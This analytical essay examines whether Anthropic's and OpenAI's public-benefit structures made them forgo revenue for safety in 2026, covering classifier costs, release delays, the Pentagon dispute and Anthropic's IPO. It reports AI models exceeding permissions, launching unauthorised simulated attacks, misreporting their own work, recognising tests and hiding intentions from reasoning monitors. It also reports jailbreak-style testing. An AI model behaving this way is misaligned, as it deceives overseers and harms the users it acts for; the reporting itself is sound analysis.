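Anthropic wrote in February that it had implemented its ASL-3 safeguards at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but gave no figure. Its researchers had published measurements for one important part of the safeguards, the classifiers, models that check conversations for help with chemical or biological weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Anthropic's researchers, described a system in which separate models checked what the user wrote and what Claude answered. Checking everything this way took a lot of computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a system that screened every exchange with a lightweight check of Claude's internal signals and sent only suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier.

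| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals in ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |
| The same, per million requests | 3,800 more | 500 |
| Added to a serving cost of $12 a month | $2.84 | $0.12 |

The two-stage design saves money by running the full check on only a few exchanges. For example, suppose a full check adds 25% to the cost of an exchange. If a quick check adds 0.5% to every exchange and sends only 2% of them to the full check, the full check adds another 0.5% on average. The total is then 1%, compared with 25% for running the full check on everything.

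The two computing costs are close to the 25% and 1% in the earlier example of a million subscribers. The safeguards against these particular dangers had become cheap enough that an ordinary company could adopt them without giving up much profit. However, Anthropic's own staff made the measurements, and they measured the two refusal figures in slightly different ways.

Classifiers for hacking probably block more legitimate requests than classifiers for weapons. Few customers need detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, but a programmer looking for a flaw in her own software may make the same request as an attacker. Anthropic's vetted access partly addresses this problem, though it requires paperwork from the customer and staff time from the company.

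Safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly on most work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that a later version scored 74.6% with safeguards and 75.3% without them on a test of scientific research tasks.

Neither measurement includes the work the classifiers required inside the company. Karnofsky describes staff from many departments working to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's systems, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decide who deserved an exemption and make sure cloud partners ran the same checks. He credits the Responsible Scaling Policy with making this happen, but isn't sure that protection against this particular misuse was worth the effort.

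### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government's June order to suspend foreign nationals' access led Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off for everyone for about 18 days.

Export controls appear to have been the cause. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, it announced that "export controls have been lifted" and that the government had approved the step. Anthropic named only Mythos 5 in that notice, but the June order covered both models. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even within the United States, which would explain why the order concerned nationality as well as location.

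The government did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic probably cut them off because it could not quickly establish the nationality of every user, including employees of its business customers. Blocking users by country would have been easy but would have left foreigners inside the United States with access.

The suspension interrupted sales of Anthropic's most capable public model weeks after the company filed to go public. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day. If Fable 5 had supplied a tenth of that, a share assumed only for illustration, Anthropic would have lost about $230 million over the 18 days, minus whatever customers spent on older Claude models instead. Neither Anthropic's public-benefit duty nor its need for revenue explains the suspension, so it is not evidence of the company's caution.

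### The Pentagon asks for fewer conditions

In February the government had instead wanted wider use of Claude. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February, three days after Anthropic published its new scaling policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves this label for suppliers that might let a foreign adversary sabotage or spy on military systems. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

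The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. The full $200 million, even if paid in one year, would have equalled only about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of roughly $4.6 billion. But Hegseth said that military contractors could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, whose clouds handled nearly half of Anthropic's 2025 sales, are both military contractors. Anthropic argued that the law applied only to contractors' work for the Pentagon. Under that reading, most of those sales would have been safe.

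Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the Pentagon had made under a separate law. While the case continued, Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies.

This dispute is better evidence of restraint than the limited release of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic knew who the customer was, what it wanted and roughly what Anthropic might lose by refusing. thezvi, who accused Anthropic of breaking its promises on scaling, credited it for this stand and trusted such decisions more than pledges about the future. An ordinary company might also have refused, to keep its staff or protect its reputation. OpenAI, which also has a public mandate, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within a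 day of Hegseth's announcement and said it had secured similar limits.

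## August–December 2026: OpenAI holds back releases, and so do ordinary companies

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI warned that Astra, its next flagship model, might be dangerously good at hacking. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Critical is the highest risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

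The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. In June, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, so the August decision is better evidence of what OpenAI would do without being asked.

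Agents that OpenAI was testing had also reached other organisations' computer systems that summer. In response, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives both the agents' behaviour and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for more safeguards, so it is hard to tell how long OpenAI would have waited because of Astra's hacking skills alone.

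OpenAI still had other models to sell during the delay. On 10 August it began offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security requests. Many of them had complained that AI models refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders under the Daybreak programme.

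Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity as a vital source of income and had made selling it a high priority for Dali Rajic, its new chief revenue officer. Restricted access was thus both a safety measure and a product the company wanted to sell.

### The Critical rating

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first time it had put a model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

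- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- Given only a general goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Researchers had disclosed these flaws only between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file.

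OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards made Astra safe enough to release. In tests using prompts designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate classifiers to catch some of the requests Astra didn't refuse, and on investigators to find and stop misuse afterwards.

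A model this good at hacking could also do damage without a malicious user. To test for this, OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks and left tempting security systems nearby that the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, two days later, gives 48% for the older model and also zero for Astra.

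Within weeks, the UK's AI Security Institute got a worse result for Astra, which was already on general sale. The institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people depend on, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The attacks were simulated, and Astra often seemed aware of this, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI's clean score was probably accurate for the situation it tested, but it was a poor guide to how the model would behave in others.

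### Who could use Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, starting with a limited set of organisations. Different groups got different functions:

| Users | What OpenAI offered them in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A small group of testers | Astra with its most advanced hacking functions |
| Approved Daybreak customers | Astra for common cyber-defence tasks |
| ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, and API customers | Astra with its standard safeguards |
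| ChatGPT's free and Go users | No access in the announced release |

Most paying customers did not have to wait long for GPT-6 Astra. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the gradual rollout frustrated users and that Altman apologised and promised wider access soon. A week after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for businesses listed the model as available in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API.

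OpenAI appears to have withheld the hacking functions out of caution, because a chip shortage cannot explain why only some functions needed special approval. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI more likely left out free users to save computing power and give people a reason to subscribe than for safety, since a $20 subscription would not deter a serious criminal.

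The safeguards also reduced what ordinary customers got for their money. OpenAI warned that its monitoring might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. A ChatGPT user could review a paused action and continue, but a task sent through the API would stop. API customers paid $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received, the same as for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Willison, 2026), so an annoyed customer could switch without paying a higher price.

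### GPT-6.1 Astra falls short

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developers' conference, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

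Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes two problems with the model. It sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, and used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done, but it had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up before a task is finished.

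These results may be connected. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to update its customer records, and the agent's password doesn't work. The agent should ask for access. A lazy one would give up, and an overly persistent one would find an employee's password in an old file, use it and report that everything went smoothly. Training that rewards agents only for finished work may encourage that kind of persistence. Jain told the Journal that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it overcome obstacles.

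Restricting GPT-6.1 Astra to vetted customers would not have solved this problem, because the model could exceed its authority even while working for an honest customer. The main worry with the original Astra had been what a malicious person might ask for, so OpenAI could limit that model's hacking functions.

It is unclear who made the final decision. Jain gave OpenAI's explanation. Neither press coverage of the decision nor *Path to Astra*'s account of the August delay mentions the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. This is only weak evidence that the committee stayed out of both decisions, because outsiders first learned of two earlier delays from its chairman's testimony in May.

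If managers made the decision themselves, OpenAI's unusual legal duties had at most an indirect effect, because the rule against considering stockholders' financial interests on safety issues applies to directors. The rule might still have influenced managers who expected the directors to back them, but nobody has shown that it did.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but thought a private company should not be making it. He argued that developers have clear financial reasons to keep the best model on the market, and that governments should be able to assess models before release. One reader replied that only the company that created a model could decide not to release it, which is roughly the legal position Jackson was objecting to.

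### What the decision cost

OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, so holding back GPT-6.1 Astra cost it only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. It also released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model for everyday work, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price.

Take an invented business customer that sends 100 million tokens a month and receives 20 million. If GPT-6.1 Astra had cost the same as GPT-6 Astra, this customer would have paid $2,000 a month for it. What OpenAI lost depends on what the customer did instead:

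| Customer's choice | Monthly payment to OpenAI | OpenAI's lost revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with GPT-6 Astra | $2,000 | $0 |
| Use GPT-6.1 Sol | $400 | $1,600 |
| Switch to Claude Fable 5 | $0 | $2,000 |

Even the second customer might not have hurt OpenAI, since serving it with a smaller model would have freed chips for other customers. The third customer does cost OpenAI money, and Jackson reported that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic.

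OpenAI released a better Astra on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have arrived. The company's run rate in August was about $40 billion a year, or $110 million a day. If the wait cost it 1% of its revenue over that period, it lost about $19 million to $52 million. At 5%, the upper figure would be about $260 million. These figures are illustrative because OpenAI has not published how many customers left or held back their spending. Little of the money spent on training was wasted, because OpenAI planned to build later GPT-6 versions on the same underlying model.

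The sums are modest for a company of that size, and a release could also have been expensive. Business customers would be the first to suffer if an agent used systems without permission and then misreported its work. An ordinary software company might well have scrapped the same product to avoid lawsuits and angry customers. The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to miss a launch date for safety reasons, but not that it would give up a lot of money to benefit the public.

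Investors could have made the decision much more expensive. On 29 September, the day after the Journal's report, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Reuters, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, 2026). By mid-November, the valuation under discussion was $1.25 trillion, and OpenAI had postponed its stock-market listing until the following year (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). At the lower valuation, $30 billion would buy about 2.4% of the company instead of 2.1%.

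Bloomberg did not link either change to GPT-6.1 Astra, and there are other plausible causes. In late September OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Jackson thought investors were already reacting badly to talk about dangerous models, which makes it less likely that OpenAI scrapped the launch for publicity, as he expected some people to claim. But investors did not necessarily want a faster release, because they might have reacted even worse to another accident.

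### GPT-6.2 and tighter limits on hacking

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a new version of Sol. Subscribers to Plus and several more expensive plans got both at once. Astra's API price fell by 20%, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Sol's stayed the same, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

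OpenAI widened access to the general model while narrowing access to its hacking functions. It rated both models Critical for cybersecurity. On a test using recent flaws in Chrome and V8, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Sol's rate was 50.5%, at a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's price.

OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky security requests and acknowledged that this would block some legitimate research. The new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. At launch, OpenAI planned to offer a version with fewer refusals only to a smaller group separately approved for Daybreak Red, according to its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These limits made the product less valuable in a market that OpenAI had made a sales priority, which is reasonably good evidence that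 it would accept some commercial loss to prevent misuse. However, a catastrophic attack using its model would also have been bad for business.

The UK's AI Security Institute soon provided more reason for the limits. It spent five months building a simulated company network, then asked GPT-6.2 Astra to obtain an administrator's encrypted password. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The average attempt took 15 hours and cost about $168 in tokens, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

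The institute tested the model on a network smaller than a real company's, with no security team watching for attacks. The model's cyber safeguards were also switched off, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the test. Each attempt cost $168, a price that would deter almost nobody, so protection depends on the safeguards and on how carefully OpenAI vets the people who can bypass them. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, no model successfully attacked a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

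The record on honesty is less reassuring. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model gave poor accounts of its own work. Yet it released both new models even though, as it disclosed in its GPT-6.2 safety report, they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. It said it was investigating the cause. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, particularly at staying within its permissions, since it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Press accounts of GPT-6.1's failures did not include scores, so outsiders cannot tell what standard OpenAI applied or whether it changed.

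The tests may also be getting less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at hiding its intentions from systems that monitor its reasoning. thezvi suspected it had done worse on some biological tests because it sensed it was being tested, but left open whether this was a conscious choice. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a good score is weaker support for releasing it.

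The timing suited OpenAI commercially. Bloomberg noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and that OpenAI was advertising that its model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI was under considerable pressure to launch something that autumn, though this does not mean it released the model too early.

### Google and Meta also wait

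Google and Meta, which have no public-benefit duty like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, also held models back that autumn. Google at first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cybersecurity workers. In September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

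When Zuckerberg mentioned the delay, Amodei had just called on the industry to slow down. Zuckerberg implied that this was unnecessary, and an example of Meta acting carefully by itself helped his case. Google had other possible motives, including making its model harder to copy. But OpenAI and Anthropic also benefited from their restrictions, so it would be unfair to disqualify only ordinary companies for having mixed motives.

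These cases show that a developer doesn't need a special legal form to hold back a risky model. Jackson had named Google, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta as trailing companies with "huge incentives" to push ahead despite safety concerns, but two of the three showed at least some restraint. A model that is good at hacking can expose any company, whatever its charter, to lawsuits, regulation and attacks on its own systems.

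A public mandate could still affect how much a company restrains itself. Google and Meta earn large profits from advertising and can afford to delay a model. OpenAI depends on selling AI and was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars. If it waited as long as they did, something must have offset the greater financial pressure to release. That could have been its mission, or its recent security failures, which gave it more reason than its rivals to fear another accident.

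Comparing the delays properly would require knowing how long each company waited, how dangerous its model was and how much revenue it gave up. OpenAI first released Astra 27 days after its August warning, but it had not announced an earlier launch date, so the 27 days don't measure the delay. There are no comparable figures for Google or Meta.

The mandate may also have influenced Google indirectly. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI had published rules for dangerous models in 2023. Once these companies had made vetted access normal, Google could adopt it with less fear of looking weak, and would have looked reckless refusing. That would support Anthropic's hope that competitors would copy its safety practices. But Google faced the same technical danger that spring and summer, and might have reached the same policy without their example.

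### The inquiry and the accord

Developers with and without a public mandate faced the same pressure from Washington. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks.

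If OpenAI knew about the inquiry by then, it had a legal reason to be careful with GPT-6.1 Astra. An agency that investigates deception would presumably take an interest in a developer that sold an AI agent after its own tests had found the agent deceptive. There is no evidence that this concern determined OpenAI's decision. But a company without a public mandate would have had just as much reason for concern, which makes it harder to attribute OpenAI's caution to its legal form.

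On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed to maintain internal controls, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the work, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it.

The accord came too late to explain Astra's delay, the scrapping of GPT-6.1 or Meta's decision. Google announced its limited release of Gemini 4 Argon a day after signing, so it could have planned the release with the accord in mind.

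If the companies keep their word, the accord will make ordinary developers look more like OpenAI, which already has a board committee for safety. OpenAI's committee can halt a profitable release under conditions that two attorneys general can enforce in court. But a company that has only signed the accord can overrule its committee's objections, and under the accord it risks embarrassment at most.

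## September–December 2026: Anthropic's public offering and the revenue it must earn

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, four weeks after signing the White House accord. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its accounts, large contracts and main risks, so outsiders could now compare what Anthropic earned with what it had promised to pay. Anthropic amended the prospectus three times in November, adding third-quarter results and then a price range.

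### An $80.7 billion loss that was mostly not spending

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business:

| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | loss of more than $8 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | profit of $974 million |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | loss of $567 million |

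The 2026 figures come from the amended filing, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), with the first quarter calculated by subtraction. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026) gives the loss for 2025.

Many headlines used a much larger figure, a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. About $72.4 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion on these terms and the shares then triple in value. The note is now worth $3 billion, so the company records a $2 billion loss, although it has paid nothing. Other shareholders will own a smaller part of the company once the investor converts,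 but the loss doesn't reduce the money the company has for chips.

Freedom Bunker treats the remaining $8 billion or so as Anthropic's underlying losses. That seems wrong, because the operating loss for the half-year was only $693 million. Over nine months, Anthropic recorded a $10.4 billion loss that came mainly from accounting for its financing agreements with partners, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). This probably explains most of the gap. thezvi puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half at a positive $3.9 billion.

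Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for its donation-matching programme and $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts. Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term computing cost "significantly more" than computing it orders years ahead. If the premium was 50%, a figure chosen for illustration, ordering the same capacity in time would have saved about $1.7 billion. A growing developer therefore has good reason to sign large contracts early, but it then has to find customers for that capacity.

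Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to stronger competition from OpenAI and to Claude models that users disliked, and also mentions problems with the rules on keeping Fable customers' data. If those rules exist to catch misuse, as they do for Anthropic's vetted security customers, a safeguard may have reduced the company's sales, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much.

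### From $518 billion to $901 billion

The published total for Anthropic's computing commitments rose by almost three-quarters between late September and 10 November. The figures cover different things:

| Date in 2026 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September | at least $518 billion | Expected infrastructure spending over a decade, from press reports |
| 20 October | more than $600 billion | Commitments in a later draft of the prospectus; Anthropic was negotiating for up to $150 billion more |
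| 26 October | about $637 billion | Contracts with seven named suppliers, added up from the public filing |
| 26 October | about $800 billion | Outsiders' broader estimates from the same filing, which left the total blank |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases, some of which run to 2045 |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same measure, updated |

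Some of the increase came from new commitments. Rijo reported that Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week before 2 November. But much of the increase came from counting more contracts over a longer period, so Anthropic did not take on $380 billion of new debts in six weeks. For this reason, Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) cautions against comparing the September and November totals directly.

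Anthropic must pay for much of this computing even if it leaves the capacity unused. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi put its cloud agreements at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. They included $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft. Other contracts set only a maximum, such as $120.5 billion for computing from SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Outsiders who added up the headline amounts may therefore have overstated what Anthropic must pay.

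### First illustration: $90 billion a year

Spread evenly over ten years, $900 billion of commitments would cost $90 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion. On this simple comparison, Anthropic would need a third more revenue just to pay for computing, before salaries, taxes and partners' fees.

The average is misleading because the contracts do not last ten years and the payments are uneven. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion fell due in the 12 months after September, and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. The rest of the schedule follows by subtraction:

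| Period | Total due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

The first year looks manageable. If Anthropic's revenue and its other costs stayed at their third-quarter levels, it would fall about $34 billion short over the year, and it had almost four times that in cash and short-term investments. The cash shortfall would be smaller because some of the costs, such as the donation charge, are not cash payments.

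The years after that are much harder. Computing and infrastructure made up about 55% of operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026. If that share holds, a computing bill of $116 billion a year implies total costs of about $213 billion, roughly three times the revenue Anthropic was earning in the autumn. Anthropic's revenue would reach that level in three years if it grew 10% per quarter, or in nine months if it kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47%.

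This calculation leaves out any computing Anthropic has yet to order, and it counts payments as costs in the year they are made. Cheaper chips or new financing could help. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the October filing, that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the article, Anthropic could pay easily if revenue kept growing exponentially, but might struggle if demand for its coding tools was near its limit.

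The revenue requirement gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep finding new users and uses for Claude until at least 2030. But a few thousand large businesses could in principle supply the revenue, so the company does not have to sell every function to everyone.

### Second illustration: a delay that costs one quarter's growth

Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5 billion between the second and third quarters. If postponing an important model for three months stopped revenue from growing in that time, the company would forgo about $5 billion. That is about 4% of its cash and short-term investments, which totaled $132 billion at the end of June and about the same at the end of September.

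On these figures, Anthropic could easily survive a single delay, so a director could not plausibly oppose one on the grounds that the company would run out of money. The assumption is also pessimistic in one respect, because customers would keep using the existing models and some of the growth would happen anyway.

But the illustration leaves out most of what would worry a manager:

- The loss might not end after three months. If revenue stayed $5 billion lower in each of the next four quarters, Anthropic would lose $20 billion, or 15% of its cash.
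- Customers might switch to a rival and stay there. Many of the largest have no long-term contract.
- Anthropic would save little on computing during the delay, because it has already promised to pay for it.
- The cash is not spare. Investors provided it largely to pay for computing, and the bills due before 2031 are more than three times as large.

A delay could also cost Anthropic more through investors' reactions than through lost sales. Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, so pricing them at the top of the range instead of the bottom would raise $6.4 billion more. A delay that made investors slightly more pessimistic during the sale could have cost as much as a quarter's growth.

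### The terms of the share sale

On 10 November Anthropic set out to raise up to $64.4 billion for itself and selling shareholders, Observer reported. Business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic expected to receive $84.6 billion after fees if the shares were priced at the middle of the proposed range. It kept the same range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November.

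At the top of the range, Anthropic would be worth about $1.02 trillion, slightly more than its $965 billion valuation in May but only about half the $2 trillion that the press had reported before the sale. The lower valuation makes capital more expensive, because raising $64.4 billion requires selling about 6.3% of the company instead of 3.2%.

According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Asianet Newsable, investors who pressed for a lower price in early November cited choppy markets, too much money already in AI, political opposition to data centres, and doubts about when large technology companies would profit from AI. None of these reasons involved Anthropic's safety restrictions. This is weak evidence that the restrictions did not lower the price, though investors who disliked them may have kept quiet or stayed away.

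The private sale also tied Anthropic more closely to its suppliers. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom sell it computing or chips, so they gain from wide use of its models as well as from their shares. Microsoft is in the same position with OpenAI.

### Who can overrule whom

Public investors get very little control in return for their money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale:

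| Holder | Votes | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No general vote and no share of profits |
| The seven co-founders together (Class F) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | Cannot elect the Trust's directors |
| Other employees (Class E) | Certain limited matters | No share of profits from this class |
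| Public investors (Class A) | One vote per share, 49.9% at most | Cannot outvote the founders on general matters |
| Mainly strategic business partners (Class N) | None, except where the law requires it | Can share in profits without general control |

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, regardless of how much money they have in the company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of them can presumably decide. Together they own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, or roughly 13% of the company. At $74 a share, Amodei's holding alone was worth about $18 billion. The founders therefore have a very large financial interest in how the market receives a release, unlike the trustees.

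Suppose the founders want to release a model and the Trust's directors want to wait. The founders cannot vote those directors out in an ordinary election. If the Trust's directors hold a majority of the seats and agree with one another, they can order a delay. However, thezvi reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares the employee has pledged to charity, so the employees who could decide that vote would be those who have pledged the most.

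Critics worried that, under the Trust's original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could weaken it. That danger has changed, because outside investors now matter less and the Trust depends more on people who work at Anthropic. This could make the Trust stronger against shareholders who want faster growth, but it would be a poor check if founders and staff became convinced that a risky release was safe.

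In October the Trust also lacked the board majority it was entitled to, because it had filled only three of its four seats, as loops described. The Amodeis and a director elected by investors held three more, and the seventh seat was empty. The chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided a three-to-three split over a release. Filling the empty seat would give the Trust's directors a four-to-three majority. thezvi calls one of the Trust's seats "trickier" than the others, which suggests that this majority may be slightly less secure than the prospectus cover implies.

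Two directors whom the Trust elected, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up a new safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. It has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

The founders' special votes end once most of the founders have left. The board will then split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders will need more than one annual meeting to replace all the directors they elect. The Trust will also no longer have founders to contend with. But thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

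*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but that it leaves decisions about access and acceptable uses to a small group. Customers and shareholders who think Claude is too restricted, or not restricted enough, can do little except leave.

Anthropic also plans to give 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which will have no general vote. At the top of the price range, the gift would be worth about $51 billion. The OpenAI Foundation received a much larger stake in its company and can also appoint every director. Anthropic divides these roles between its trustees, who gain nothing when the share price rises, and its charitable fund, which cannot influence a release.

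### Six per cent of research computing in one week

Anthropic gives no total for safety spending in its prospectus. The closest figure comes from its September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

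Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. Improving a model's ability to follow instructions, for example, might help both. One week is also a small sample, and a safety team that had finished a large experiment the week before would look less busy than it usually was.

Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni reports it as safety's share of the computing for research that AI carried out itself, which would mean that Anthropic's AI agents used a larger share of their computing for safety than its researchers did overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), which dates the sample to 13–20 July, reports it as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven research, whether or not that research concerned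 safety.

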